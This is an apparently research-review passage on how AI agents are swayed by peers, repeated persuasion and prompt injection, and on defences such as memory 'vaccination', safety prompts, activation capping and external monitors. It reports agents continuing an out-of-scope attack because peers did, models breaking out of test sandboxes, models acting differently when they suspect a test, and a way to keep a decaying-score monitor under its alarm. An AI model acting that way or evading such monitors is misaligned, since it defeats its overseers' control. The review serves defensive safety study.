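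Agents mentioned their peers in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for several days and coordinated the attack on an unsanctioned message board. In one message that OpenAI later published, quoted by Laurmaa, an agent acknowledged that the exploit was out of scope but decided to continue, writing "task impossible, peers doing it".

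That message also gives the impossible task as a reason, so it doesn't establish that the peers caused the decision. The agents on the board were also not a random sample. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Seeing others cheat may have given them an excuse for something they were already doing.

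Training is another possible cause. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents and encourages them to achieve objectives together. That training might lead a model to follow its peers even if it had read few messages. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give the same agents the same impossible tasks with the board empty, with neutral messages on it, and with reports of the attack on it.

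### Repeated contact with hostile agents

A simulation of New York City seems to offer the clearest evidence that repeated contact weakens agents' resistance to persuasion. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) had 150 agents travel to assigned destinations while 100 hostile agents tried to persuade them to take routes past advertising billboards. The travellers didn't know which agents were hostile. All the agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model, which the researchers retrained between rounds.

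Sinha, Das and colleagues then analysed 1,500 journeys from the records. Of the travellers who met one hostile agent, 56.6% passed at least one billboard, compared with 94.8% of those who had several hostile contacts. The researchers attribute the difference to persistent influence that accumulates.

The same increase could occur even if repetition didn't make agents more suggestible. If each contact had an independent 56.6% chance of success, three or four contacts would be enough to reach 94.8%. The published comparison puts all journeys with more than one contact in a single group, so it can't rule this out.

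The figures may not measure the effect of the contacts. A traveller counts as susceptible if it ever reaches a billboard, whether or not anyone persuaded it to go there. Travellers rejected more than 90% of billboard suggestions at the next move, so many of the later visits may have been accidental. The analysis has no comparison group of travellers who met no hostile agents, so it can't show how often accidental visits happened.

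Causation could also run the other way, because a lost traveller spends longer in the city and so meets more hostile agents and passes more billboards. The number of contacts would then predict billboard visits even if the travellers ignored everything they heard. Sinha, Das and colleagues report that stronger attacks went with longer detours, but either direction of causation could explain this.

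Other figures have similar problems. The researchers found a 100% susceptibility rate for "delayed compromise", but they define this category as journeys in which an agent resists at first and gives in later, so the rate is 100% by definition. They also report that 84.6% of travellers who rejected their first bad suggestion were still manipulated later. One refusal is therefore not proof of safety, but this figure doesn't show that resistance weakened, because a traveller with a constant chance of giving in to each suggestion would also fail eventually.

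A better version would assign the number of hostile contacts at random, keep the journey the same length and record whether the traveller followed each suggestion. If travellers followed a fourth suggestion more often than a first one that had the same wording and came at the same point on the route, that would be evidence of conditioning.

### Messages that reinforce a belief

Hostile agents in the simulation argued against the travellers' goals. An agent could also agree with another and push it further in the same direction. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in 30-turn conversations between two copies of Llama 3.1 8B.

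One copy played one of 3,309 personas, each with a background taken from a respondent to a large American survey. The other copy first found out which belief mattered to that persona, then tried either to make this belief more extreme or to promote one that the persona considered unimportant. In the control conversations, it discussed the same belief neutrally.

Every five turns, the researchers asked the persona how important the belief was, how warmly it felt towards supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would accept violent protest or go to war. They left these questions out of the conversation history so that the answers could not affect later turns. They compared the two approaches with a difference of differences:

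Δ = (R − R₀) − (P − P₀)

R is the score after reinforcing an important belief, and P is the score after promoting an unimportant one. R₀ and P₀ are the scores in the matching neutral conversations. A positive Δ means reinforcement had the larger effect.

Both approaches made the answers more extreme, and Δ was positive on all six measures. Two other open models showed the same general pattern. For stated opinions, this design is close to the fixed-request test, because the questions stay the same and the control has the same length and subject. Something in the content of the messages must therefore have changed the answers.

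Most measures rose sharply early in the conversation, then levelled off or fell, much as most of the belief changes in Geng and colleagues' persuasion tests came early. The experiment shows that one agent's messages can shift another's answers, but gives little reason to think thirty turns are much more dangerous than ten.

The advantage of reinforcement is also less certain than six positive results suggest. Seckin and colleagues report that Δ was above zero from the start of the conversation, which they attribute to stronger initial attachment to important beliefs. But subtracting the neutral controls should have removed that difference. Either the first measurement already included some influence, or the groups were unequal from the start.

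The important and unimportant beliefs also differed in content. The unimportant ones came from a list of trivial preferences, such as mountains over beaches, while the important ones included the effects of financial hardship at home. A persona can more plausibly give money or time to relieve hardship than to promote mountains, so part of the gap may come from the topics rather than from the match with an existing belief.

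The larger problem with applying these results to security is that the agents were role-playing. A model that convincingly plays a person whose friend keeps stirring up their emotions should report stronger feelings. The agents had no money to give and no war to join, and they said so in some replies. Removing those replies didn't change the main pattern, but rewording the war question changed the results for that question.

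The finding still gives a reason to test, on working agents, whether an attacker gains more by encouraging an agent to complete its task than by arguing with its rules. On the evidence view, it takes less text to bring out behaviour that a model already leans towards. Check Point's agent needed the forbidden file to finish its report, so the teammates' reversals may have supported a course it was already close to taking.

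### One instruction that spreads, and an example that stops it

Influence can spread through a team without repetition. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents began an ordinary research task, the researchers sent one of them an order intended to destroy equipment. They never sent it directly to the manager or to the agent that controlled the robot, so the agents had to pass it on for it to cause damage.

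The agents passed the order on in their own words, so a later recipient saw what looked like a request from a colleague and could not see the original source. The source is lost in the same way when an agent saves a stranger's claim as a fact. For the order to spread, each agent on the route only has to accept one message. Additional routes give the order more chances to arrive, which could make a large team vulnerable even if no agent became more compliant.

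Peigné and colleagues tested two kinds of defence. One added safety instructions to each agent's system prompt. The other, which they call vaccination, planted a false first memory in which the agent had already received a malicious request and handled it safely. Each kind had passive versions, in which the agent only had to be wary or refuse, and active versions, in which it also acted to stop the request from spreading. The false memories described different attacks from the one in the test.

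The table gives averages over five OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier, with 36 simulations per model and defence. The last column comes from a separate test of how often agents accepted odd but harmless requests.

| Defence | Simulations without the damage | Harmless odd requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
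| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Active vaccination reduced the number of successful attacks from 42 to 18 out of 180. It beat active instructions by only four simulations, which could easily be chance. But instructions clearly made agents more suspicious of harmless requests, while the vaccines hardly changed how agents treated them. With active instructions, the later of the two GPT-4o versions stopped every attack but accepted only 16.7% of harmless odd requests, down from 91.7%.

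The results differed greatly between models, which the averages do not show. GPT-4o mini prevented the damage in half of the simulations with or without the passive vaccine, and in 86.1% with the active vaccine. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the active vaccine lowered the rate from 86.1% to 80.6%, and both kinds of instruction lowered it further. With 36 simulations per condition, the active vaccine's drop amounts to two successes, which is weak evidence of harm, but the results do not justify assuming that a vaccine will help every model.

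Vaccination relies on the same weakness that Patlan and colleagues exploited, a model's tendency to act on text presented as its own past. One remembered example seems to have shown the agents what to refuse more precisely than a general warning did. This suggests that the defence need not greatly reduce cooperation, but accepting a few strange requests is a narrow measure of cooperation. Peigné and colleagues did not measure how well the vaccinated teams did their research, and they acknowledge that their attacks were simple.

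They also suggest that agents may change after several exposures to similar or contradictory messages, but they did not vary the number of exposures. Check Point's results make this gap important. A single false memory of refusing an order may be enough when one colleague passes the order on, but it might not be when eight colleagues first refuse the order and then report carrying it out.

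## The case for making the model itself resist

Developers can make a model harder to sway by planting a memory of having refused an order, training it to resist, giving it standing instructions, letting it reason before it acts, or adjusting its internal calculations as it runs. The argument for these methods is that only the model reads everything relevant to what a request means.

Suppose an agent is about to email a spreadsheet to an outside address. The email is routine if the user gave the agent that address earlier because it belongs to their accountant, but it may be theft if the address came from a web page. A filter that checks one message at a time gets the same words in both cases, while the model reads the user's instruction, the page and the record of its own actions together. A company could give the filter the full transcript, but the filter would then need roughly the agent's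 own understanding to judge it. It would have to be another language model reading the same persuasive text, and it might be misled by it as well.

Resistance built into a model also carries over to every product that uses the model, including those whose makers never thought about manipulation, whereas someone has to design limits outside the model again for each new set of tools.

The argument has two gaps. The model sees only what is in its context, which leaves out other sessions and the origins of saved notes when those have been lost. It can also misjudge what it does see. In one transcript that Talokar and colleagues published from STING, their automated tester for agents, GPT-5.1 refused two requests and then answered a milder version of the same question, even though both refusals were still in its context.

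### Telling the agent to judge the whole conversation

The simplest way to use the model's wider view is to prompt the model to consider the whole conversation. Talokar and colleagues added a short safety prompt to the agent's standing instructions, telling it to help with valid goals but to refuse once the request or the conversation so far clearly revealed a harmful plan, even if the current step looked harmless. They compared this with Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter that checks each user message separately. The table gives the relative change in task scores for English conversations.

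| Agent | Harmful tasks, message filter | Harmful tasks, safety prompt | Harmless tasks, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | −3.8% | −38.9% | −5.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.3% | −13.8% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.2% | −41.1% | −2.0% |

This supports the case fairly directly, because the agent received the same innocent-looking messages as the filter and did much better once it considered them together.

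The paper's headline 37.3% reduction from the safety prompt is an average over seven languages for Qwen3-Next alone. It measures how much of the harmful task the agent completed, not how many attacks succeeded. GPT-5.1 had smaller reductions, from 13.8% to 25.7% in the three languages tested. The prompt did not make Qwen3-Next safe, either. A 38.9% cut lowers its English score from 67.8 to about 41, which is still above the 35.1 it scored with no defence when the attacker asked for the whole task at once.

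Two other filters did no better overall. OpenAI's moderation service checked the agent's replies as well as the user's messages, and lowered Qwen3-Next's harmful score by 10% on average. Llama Guard can read a whole conversation, so in principle it could spot a task divided across several messages. But it rejected 47.2% of harmless prompts in a preliminary test, and the researchers left it out of the main comparison.

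The safety prompt's effect on harmless tasks is less certain than it appears from the last column, because each of those tasks came in a single message. A prompt that tells an agent to watch for suspicious sequences is most likely to cause false refusals in long, legitimate conversations, and the tests included none.

Anthropic reports a similar benefit from the safety instructions on claude.ai. They improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests, according to the model's system card, a report on tests made before release. Anthropic reports the same for Claude Mythos 5.1. Cisco tested all fifteen models without system prompts, so its success rates leave out whatever protection such instructions add.

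### Reasoning before the reply

In Cisco's tests, Conley and Chang ran Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and on, and changed nothing else. With reasoning on, the success rate fell from 88.3% to 43.5% for multi-turn attacks and from 34.2% to 24.0% for single prompts. Cisco, quoted in SC Media, calls for moving protection outside the model because it found that no base model withstands repeated attacks. But one setting halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on this model, which is a good reason to keep working on the model too.

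Reasoning could help with divided tasks, because a model that writes out its thoughts can consider what the last five requests add up to before it answers the sixth. STING tests this more directly than Cisco's chats do, and the benefit was smaller in STING. The table gives AgentHarm scores for the harmful tasks, so lower is safer.

| Agent and setting | English | Ukrainian | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
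| Qwen3-Next, Instruct | 72.8 | 75.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-Next, Thinking | 65.2 | 64.2 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 34.1 | 37.1 | 40.5 |
| GPT-5.1, medium | 30.3 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.1, high | 31.5 | 35.0 | 35.4 |

Talokar and colleagues conclude that medium reasoning is safer than high, but their results better support the claim that going from medium to high brought no further benefit. The scores favor medium in all three languages, but by only 1 to 3 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 5. The difference between the two Qwen models may not come from reasoning alone, because the variants were trained separately. In English, the Thinking variant scored lower, but slightly more attacks on it completed every step of the attacker's plan (87.5%, compared with 85.2% for the other variant).

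The earlier commitment experiments are another reason for caution, because models that reason before answering still complied much more often after a smaller, related request.

### Activation capping

Prompts and reasoning both add text to the context, and later text can weaken its effect. Activation capping, the defence that Lu and colleagues built on their measure of persona drift, works on the model's activations instead. Despite its name, it sets a minimum for how close the model stays to its usual assistant character.

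At each layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, h. The assistant axis at that layer is another list, v, which points from the average of many played roles towards the normal assistant. Capping replaces h as follows:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h,v⟩ is the projection of h onto the axis, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. A high value means the model is close to its assistant character. The threshold τ is the lowest value allowed. If the projection is above τ, ⟨h,v⟩ − τ is positive, so the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the projection is below τ, the minimum is the shortfall, a negative number, and subtracting it times v raises the projection to τ.

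Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let τ = 2. Suppose the model computes h = (3, −1).

- The projection is 3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1.
- The shortfall is min(1 − 2, 0) = −1.
- The new activation is (3, −1) + (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, −0.2).
- Its projection is 3.6 × 0.6 + (−0.2) × 0.8 = 2, exactly the threshold.

The part of h at right angles to the axis has not changed. This matters because that part carries most of what the model is computing about the actual subject. If h had been (3, 2), its projection would have been 3.4, and capping would have left it alone. (With a v of any other length, the same formula would miss the threshold.)

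Capping one layer had little useful effect, so the researchers capped several neighbouring layers at once and at every token. The best settings covered 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Of the four thresholds they tried, one close to the average projection of the model's normal assistant replies best balanced safety and ability. A threshold there will slightly raise the projections of many ordinary replies, so capping acts routinely and not only in extreme cases.

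With these settings, the two models gave nearly 60% fewer harmful responses to 1,100 attacks that assigned them a harmful persona. Their scores did not get worse on four benchmarks, which tested instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is impressive because crude ways of making a model safer usually make it less useful.

Even with a 60% reduction, many attacks would still succeed. Without capping, such attacks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time on the models the researchers studied, so the same cut would leave rates of roughly 26% to 35%. The researchers also chose the layers and threshold using results from these attacks and benchmarks, so the reduction would probably be somewhat smaller on new attacks.

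The evidence on long conversations is thinner. In a few case studies, the researchers replayed a conversation with capping on and kept every user message the same. In one, an uncapped Qwen gradually came to endorse a user's delusions about AI consciousness, while the capped version hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. But a real user would have reacted to the changed replies, and an attacker would have tried a different approach. The replays show that capping can prevent a known failure when the user's messages stay the same, but they don't test whether it withstands someone who adapts.

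In one of these conversations, the drift also reversed without intervention. The first message cast Qwen as a broker of inside information, and it answered several unethical questions in that role. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research. Answering these moved the model back towards its assistant character, and it refused the next harmful request in half the runs. Routine work may therefore weaken a harmful influence, much as the evidence view predicts for a long record of normal answers.

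For agents, the main doubt is whether an attack has to move the model along this axis at all. Copying text from a repository into a form is the kind of bounded technical task that caused little drift, so a BioShocking agent might never have fallen below the threshold. A model can copy credentials without identifying them as credentials, and still act as a polite, competent assistant. Capping should work best against attacks that change who the model seems to be, and much less well against attacks that hide what an action means.

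Capping also requires access to the model's internal calculations, so a company that rents a proprietary model cannot add it. Lu and colleagues tested no reasoning models and no leading commercial models.

### Training on conversations and on sources

Most safety training teaches a model to decide whether to help with a request. Training on multi-turn attacks extends this to whole conversations. An attacker model talks to the model under training, and the developer keeps the conversations in which the model under training gave in. To each one, the developer adds a better reply at the point where the model should have acted differently. The developer trains the model on these corrected conversations, uses the attacker to look for new weaknesses, and repeats the cycle. Conley and Chang cite MTSA (Multi-Turn Safety Alignment), which improves models through repeated rounds of this kind.

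It is hard to choose where in a conversation the training examples should start correcting the model's replies. If they correct only the final, plainly harmful reply, the model may still complete every earlier part of a divided task. If they correct the second reply, the model may learn to refuse things that thousands of honest users ask. The training data therefore has to include harmless conversations that begin the same way as the attacks, or the model will learn to refuse based on the opening rather than the harmful plan.

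Asking a question is often better than refusing or complying. In tests on tracking and surveillance, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in the conversation than previous models, for example by asking what a tool was for before building it. An honest user can answer in a few seconds, but an attacker has to invent a cover story that stays consistent with every later request.

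Another kind of training teaches the model to rank instructions by source. The developer's rules come first, then the user's requests, and the model should not follow instructions in text from web pages, files or tools. Trainers can teach this by putting the same sentence in different places. The model learns to act on "send me the report" when the user writes it, but to treat it as part of the page when it appears in a web page the user wanted summarized. The fine-tuning that almost eliminated memory attacks on a small Qwen model, at least in single-step tasks, taught a similar distinction.

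Ranking sources by authority works only if text is labeled with its correct source. If an agent has saved a stranger's claim as a plain fact, or a button on a website has filled in the user's message, the text gets more authority than it should. Ranking also doesn't help when the attacker is the user, as in STING. BioShocking is an intermediate case, because the steps on the page carried some of the user's authority. The model then has to judge how far the user's request extends, which it can't determine from a ranking of sources.

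In EPFL's *How attackers persuade AI agents to break the rules*, Ayush Tarun, one of STING's creators, says that studies exposing weaknesses far outnumber those offering practical defences. He also says that safety was an afterthought for the models already in use.

### A lower start or a slower climb

On the evidence view, training could protect a model in two ways. It could make the model less inclined to misbehave at the start of a conversation, or it could reduce the effect of each further piece of text. The difference matters for agents with long contexts, because lowering the initial inclination only delays misbehavior if evidence keeps accumulating at the same rate.

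In 2024, tests of fine-tuning against many-shot attacks found that it lowered the attacks' initial success rate but did not slow the rise in that rate as more examples were added. That result is old and covers only one kind of training, so it doesn't show whether newer methods do better.

The two effects are easy to confuse. In the earlier worked example, lowering the starting log odds from −6 to −8 raised the threshold from 36 examples to 64. Keeping the start at −6 and cutting the weight of the examples, γ, by a quarter would also raise it to 64. If a developer reports only the length of attack needed to break the model, that figure doesn't show which change occurred.

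To tell whether training lowered a model's initial compliance or slowed its rise with context length, researchers would measure compliance at several lengths, before and after training, and convert the rates to log odds. The gap between the two curves would be the same at every length if training had only lowered initial compliance, but would widen as the context grew if training had slowed the rise.

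Cisco's Grok results allow a rough version of this comparison, with reasoning in place of training. On single prompts, reasoning reduced the odds of success by a factor of 1.6. If each multi-turn attack amounts to five equal tries, as assumed before, the observed rates imply that each try succeeded 35% of the time without reasoning and 11% with it, which reduces the odds by a factor of 4.4. Assuming ten tries gives a factor of 4.1. If reasoning had only lowered the starting odds, the factor for multi-turn attacks should also have been about 1.6.

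So reasoning seems to have helped more within conversations than at the start. The accumulated text may have had less influence, or the model may have recognized a repeated attempt. Cisco's multi-turn attacks could also have used approaches that reasoning handles well, since the single prompts came from a different set. Claude Sonnet 5's earlier questions about purpose may also reflect more than a lower start, because they depend on noticing where a conversation is going. But neither result comes from testing one model at several conversation lengths before and after training.

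### What developers report about their own models

In Anthropic's recent system cards, resistance to prompt injection keeps improving or at least holds steady, while behaviour in multi-turn conversations hardly changes.

| Model | Multi-turn conversations | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Comparable to Sonnet 4.6 on surveillance | Better than Sonnet 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Better than Opus 5 on biological weapons, worse on surveillance and influence operations | Similar to or better than Opus 5 |

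The entry for Opus 5.5 comes from Anthropic's *System Card*, published on 22 September 2026. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also fit the multi-turn half of the pattern. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as in line with Opus 4.8, except that some of its replies about reducing harm were too long and detailed. It describes Mythos 5.1 as about as good as Mythos 5.

One explanation is that injection has a clearer right answer. A model should not follow orders from a web page, so trainers can mark each response right or wrong and produce as many examples as they like. When a user's own requests gradually become more worrying, reasonable people disagree about where the model should stop. The results may also have little room to improve if the models already do well, and Anthropic has changed some of the tests, including the surveillance suite for Sonnet 5.

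The mixed result for Opus 5.5 suggests that resistance is not a single general trait that training strengthens or weakens. The model did better in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance. Its replies to single harmful requests were also slightly worse than those of Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances.

Other developers have disclosed less about how well their models resist prompt injection. VentureBeat compared the cards for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, both since superseded. OpenAI published scores on prompt-injection benchmarks, but did not break them down by the kind of tool the agent was using or show how they changed with repeated attempts. Google called Gemini 3 its most secure model and reported improvements over older models, but not absolute attack success rates. A buyer could not have used either card to estimate what a persistent attacker would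 achieve.

The largest recent change in how Claude models behave as agents was measured in a test without an attacker. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out, much as the agent in Check Point's finance test could finish its report only by opening a forbidden folder. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. If developers can reduce rule-breaking that much between versions, the case for working on the model looks considerably stronger.

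Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. Such suspicion probably doesn't fully explain the good behaviour, since Opus 5.5 voiced it less often and broke out in only 3.3% of scenarios. It would still be useful to know whether Opus 5.5's rate stays that low when ten teammates report that they have already broken out.

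### An agent that can still be corrected

The main objection to training for resistance is that the most resistant agent would be useless. An agent that never changed its plans would keep looking for a file in the old folder after someone had moved it, and would pay an invoice after its user had cancelled the order. It would also be dangerous, because it would ignore its owner when the owner was right.

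Making a model more resistant can also make it refuse harmless requests. In the simulated chemistry laboratory, strict safety instructions made one version of GPT-4o reject most requests that were odd but harmless. A more helpful model can also refuse fewer malicious requests. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5, without the extra safeguards used in Anthropic's products, helped with legitimate and ambiguous security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious ones least often.

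Defenders of trained resistance can fairly answer that the aim is to let an agent change its mind, but only for good reasons. Most tests cannot check whether training achieves this, because they count only how often attacks succeed, and an agent that ignores everybody would get a perfect score.

A better test would give the agent the same change with and without a good reason to accept it. Suppose an agent is about to pay a supplier. In one version, the user phones the supplier and then gives the agent a new account number in the current conversation. In the other, the same number arrives in an email from an unknown address. The wording and the position in the context stay the same, so only the source differs. Other pairs would vary the evidence instead. A tool result that shows a file in its new location is a good reason to look there, while a stranger's claim that the file has moved is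 at most a reason to check.

Researchers would then report two rates:

- C, the share of runs in which the agent changes course when it should
- U, the share of runs in which it changes course when it should not

An agent that never changes course has C = U = 0%, and one that obeys everybody has C = U = 100%. The difference C − U is zero for both, which is appropriate because neither can tell a good reason from a bad one. Runs with no new text would show how often the agent changes course by chance.

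The test needs to count separately how often the agent asks the user a question. If every question counted as a success, an agent that asked about everything would get a perfect score while frustrating its user. People who face constant questions also stop reading them, and can then approve an attacker's account number without noticing.

To test the effect of repetition, the researchers would send the same unjustified message once, four times and sixteen times. If U rises, repetition is weakening the agent's resistance. After each series, they would send a genuine correction from the user. If C falls, the attack has made the agent stubborn, and it might now reject the user it should listen to. In the live tests with OpenClaw agents, Ash passed something like this check. It had promised to leave its server, but dropped the promise as soon as its owner told it to stay.

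The right balance between the two rates depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. A flexible agent might have C = 95% and U = 20%, and a rigid one C = 40% and U = 2%. If 999 of every 1,000 proposed changes are justified and one is an attack, the flexible agent misses about 50 justified changes and gives in to 0.2 attacks on average, while the rigid one misses about 599 and gives in to 0.02. The rigid agent is better only if a successful attack does more than about 3,000 times as much damage as a missed justified change.

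Training an agent to resist repeated prompts surely isn't justified if it only looks up opening hours, but it might be if the agent can send out an employer's credentials. Many agents do both kinds of work, so training would have to make them resist repeated requests for credentials without making them equally resistant to repeated requests about opening hours.

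## The case for limits outside the model

The program that carries out an agent's tool calls can check each call first and block it if necessary, whatever the model has read or concluded. These limits range from a monitor that scores the whole conversation to a rule that removes the email tool once the agent has opened a stranger's message.

The argument for relying on them has four premises:

1. Enough text, or enough attempts, can get any model to take a harmful action.
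2. Attackers can supply that text.
3. An ordinary program that enforces a rule does not give way to text.
4. Developers can write such rules without making the agent useless.

If all four hold, the security of an agent with dangerous permissions should not depend on the model's judgement.

No developer can currently show that a model will withstand the next attack, and that is reason enough not to rely on a model to protect an employer's credentials. Attackers beat all 13 models in the Gray Swan competition. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that bypassed two trained defences in combination every time, and twelve others with similar ease. The argument does not require every model to give way, which nobody has proved. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, withstood every attempt at one kind of injection in a restricted coding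 environment.

How easily attackers can supply the text depends on the product. Anyone can write to a public support agent, but outsiders have much less opportunity to influence an agent that reads only a company's own files.

Text can't persuade a program that enforces a fixed rule, such as a ban on attachments to outside addresses, but it can persuade a second language model that reviews the first one's actions. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), such a reviewer is often the only alternative that commercial agents offer to asking the user. Programs also have bugs. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes a flaw in Claude's Chrome extension, which waited for a click before running a built-in task but never checked that the click was real. Another extension could therefore forge a click without persuading the model.

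The premise about usefulness is the hardest to defend, and most of the evidence on specific limits bears on it.

External limits don't depend on resolving the dispute about accumulation. A rule against reading an employer's repository while an untrusted page is open would have stopped BioShocking whether or not the puzzle had any effect.

### Scoring a whole sequence

Filters that read one message at a time hardly affected STING's divided tasks, so a monitor needs some memory of what came before. A simple design gives each message a suspicion score, s(t), and keeps a running score that fades:

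S(t) = λS(t−1) + s(t)

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old score the monitor keeps each turn. The monitor scores each message separately when λ is 0 and keeps all of the old score when λ is 1.

In this illustrative example, λ is 0.8 and the alarm goes off at 1.2. A separate filter blocks any single message that scores 0.7 or more.

| Turn | Message score | Running score |
|---|---|---|
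| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.42 |

No message reaches 0.7, but the running score sets off the alarm at turn five.

Harmless messages rarely score zero, because ordinary requests can resemble suspicious ones. If every message scores s, the running score approaches s/(1 − λ), which is 5s here. If each message scores 0.20, the running score approaches 1.0 and never triggers the alarm, but at 0.25 it approaches 1.25 and triggers the alarm at turn 15. A nurse asking routine questions about drug doses might therefore trigger it over a long shift.

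An attacker can exploit the way earlier scores fade. Messages that each score 0.24 never trigger the alarm. If the attacker in the table sends one harmless message, scoring zero, after each suspicious one, the running score peaks at 1.09, too low to trigger the alarm. Raising λ to 0.9 would catch this attack, but it would also flag the harmless conversation, whose messages each score 0.20, by turn nine.

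*SafeDream* (2026) uses an older statistical method, the cumulative sum, to deal with long harmless conversations:

G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + Λ(t) − κ)

Λ(t) is the log odds that the conversation is risky at turn t, and κ is the average of Λ(t) in harmless conversations. The cumulative score stays near zero in an ordinary conversation, however long it runs. But earlier turns always count in full, so the score for a harmless conversation on a slightly more sensitive subject than average will keep climbing until it triggers the alarm.

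### What monitors catch and what they flag by mistake

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) shows that averaging message scores doesn't work, because twenty messages that each score 0.5 have the same average as one. Corll's monitor instead starts from the highest single score and adds to it based on the share of suspicious turns and the variety of suspicious phrases. It matches fixed text patterns and uses no language model, so an attacker can't use persuasion to stop an alarm.

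The monitor caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%). Nearly all the attacks were assembled artificially from known attack phrases, which are easy for a pattern matcher to detect. The monitor caught no attacks in two other collections, one of gradual escalation and one of social engineering. Corll considers these attacks out of scope because their wording is innocuous, but they matter most for cumulative conditioning.

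Even a 1.2% false-alarm rate is a burden when attacks are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, a service with 100,000 conversations would get about 91 correct alarms and 1,200 false ones.

The clearest evidence that conversation history helps detection comes from *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), which ran the same detector with and without the user's earlier messages. Including them cut the share of harmless conversations flagged from 51.2% to 22.0%, and the share of attacks missed from 6.3% to 4.2%. Even with this improvement, a monitor that stops more than one in five harmless conversations is unusable as an automatic block. *THRD* (2026), which also scores risk across turns, missed fewer than 3% of attacks at its lowest threshold. However, a low threshold makes attacks easy to catch, and the paper concludes that avoiding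 false alarms is the harder problem.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes a monitor trained on artificial conversations and tested on 750 attacks written by people and 222 ordinary chats. The monitor scored the attack higher than the chat in 91.9% of possible pairs (guessing would give 50%). Two general safety models that can read whole conversations, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, were nearly perfect on the artificial data. On the human data, Qwen3Guard still scored 99.7%, but Llama Guard 3 fell to 69.5%, so good results on artificial attacks evidently don't always carry over to ones written by people.

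Every conversation in that test had three user messages. This precaution is important because in an older collection, every gradual attack had three user messages and every comparison had one, so a program that only counted messages would have scored perfectly. The attacks and the chats in that test still came from different collections, though, so a monitor might partly be detecting differences in style.

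Monitoring an agent's actions makes more sense than monitoring its words. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that records each tool call and tracks which files came from which data. It does not use the agent's account of its work, which is sensible because Check Point's agent never named its teammates as a reason for breaking the rule.

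The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 forbidden actions and raised five false alerts on 120 permitted ones. It caught 69 of the 80 actions that were forbidden only because of earlier steps, but only 16 when it had no memory of those steps. When the researchers used it to block actions by an agent running on Llama 3.1 8B, attacked runs that ended in harm fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100. These good results depend on complete records. With some records missing, the monitor caught 51 of the 80 actions, and the agent completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks.

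### Fresh contexts and structured facts

A monitor reacts to manipulative text that is already in the context. Developers can also keep such text from reaching the model that chooses the actions.

An agent that needs the total from an invoice can pass the job to a second model that starts with an empty context, has no tools and receives only the invoice. This quarantined model returns an amount and a date in a fixed format. A manipulative invoice can falsify those two values, but it can't pass persuasive sentences to the main agent. The agent could process a hundred such invoices without accumulating any of their text.

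The main agent doesn't need to see the values either. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the quarantined model stores an address under a placeholder name. The main model uses the placeholder in its tool call, and an ordinary program substitutes the address just before the call runs.

*CapLite* (2026) adds a check that recipients, accounts and amounts appear in the user's request. An account number that appears only in an email fails this check, even if its format is correct. The drawback is that the payment also fails when a user writes "pay this invoice" without giving the account number. *CapLite* does not restrict message bodies.

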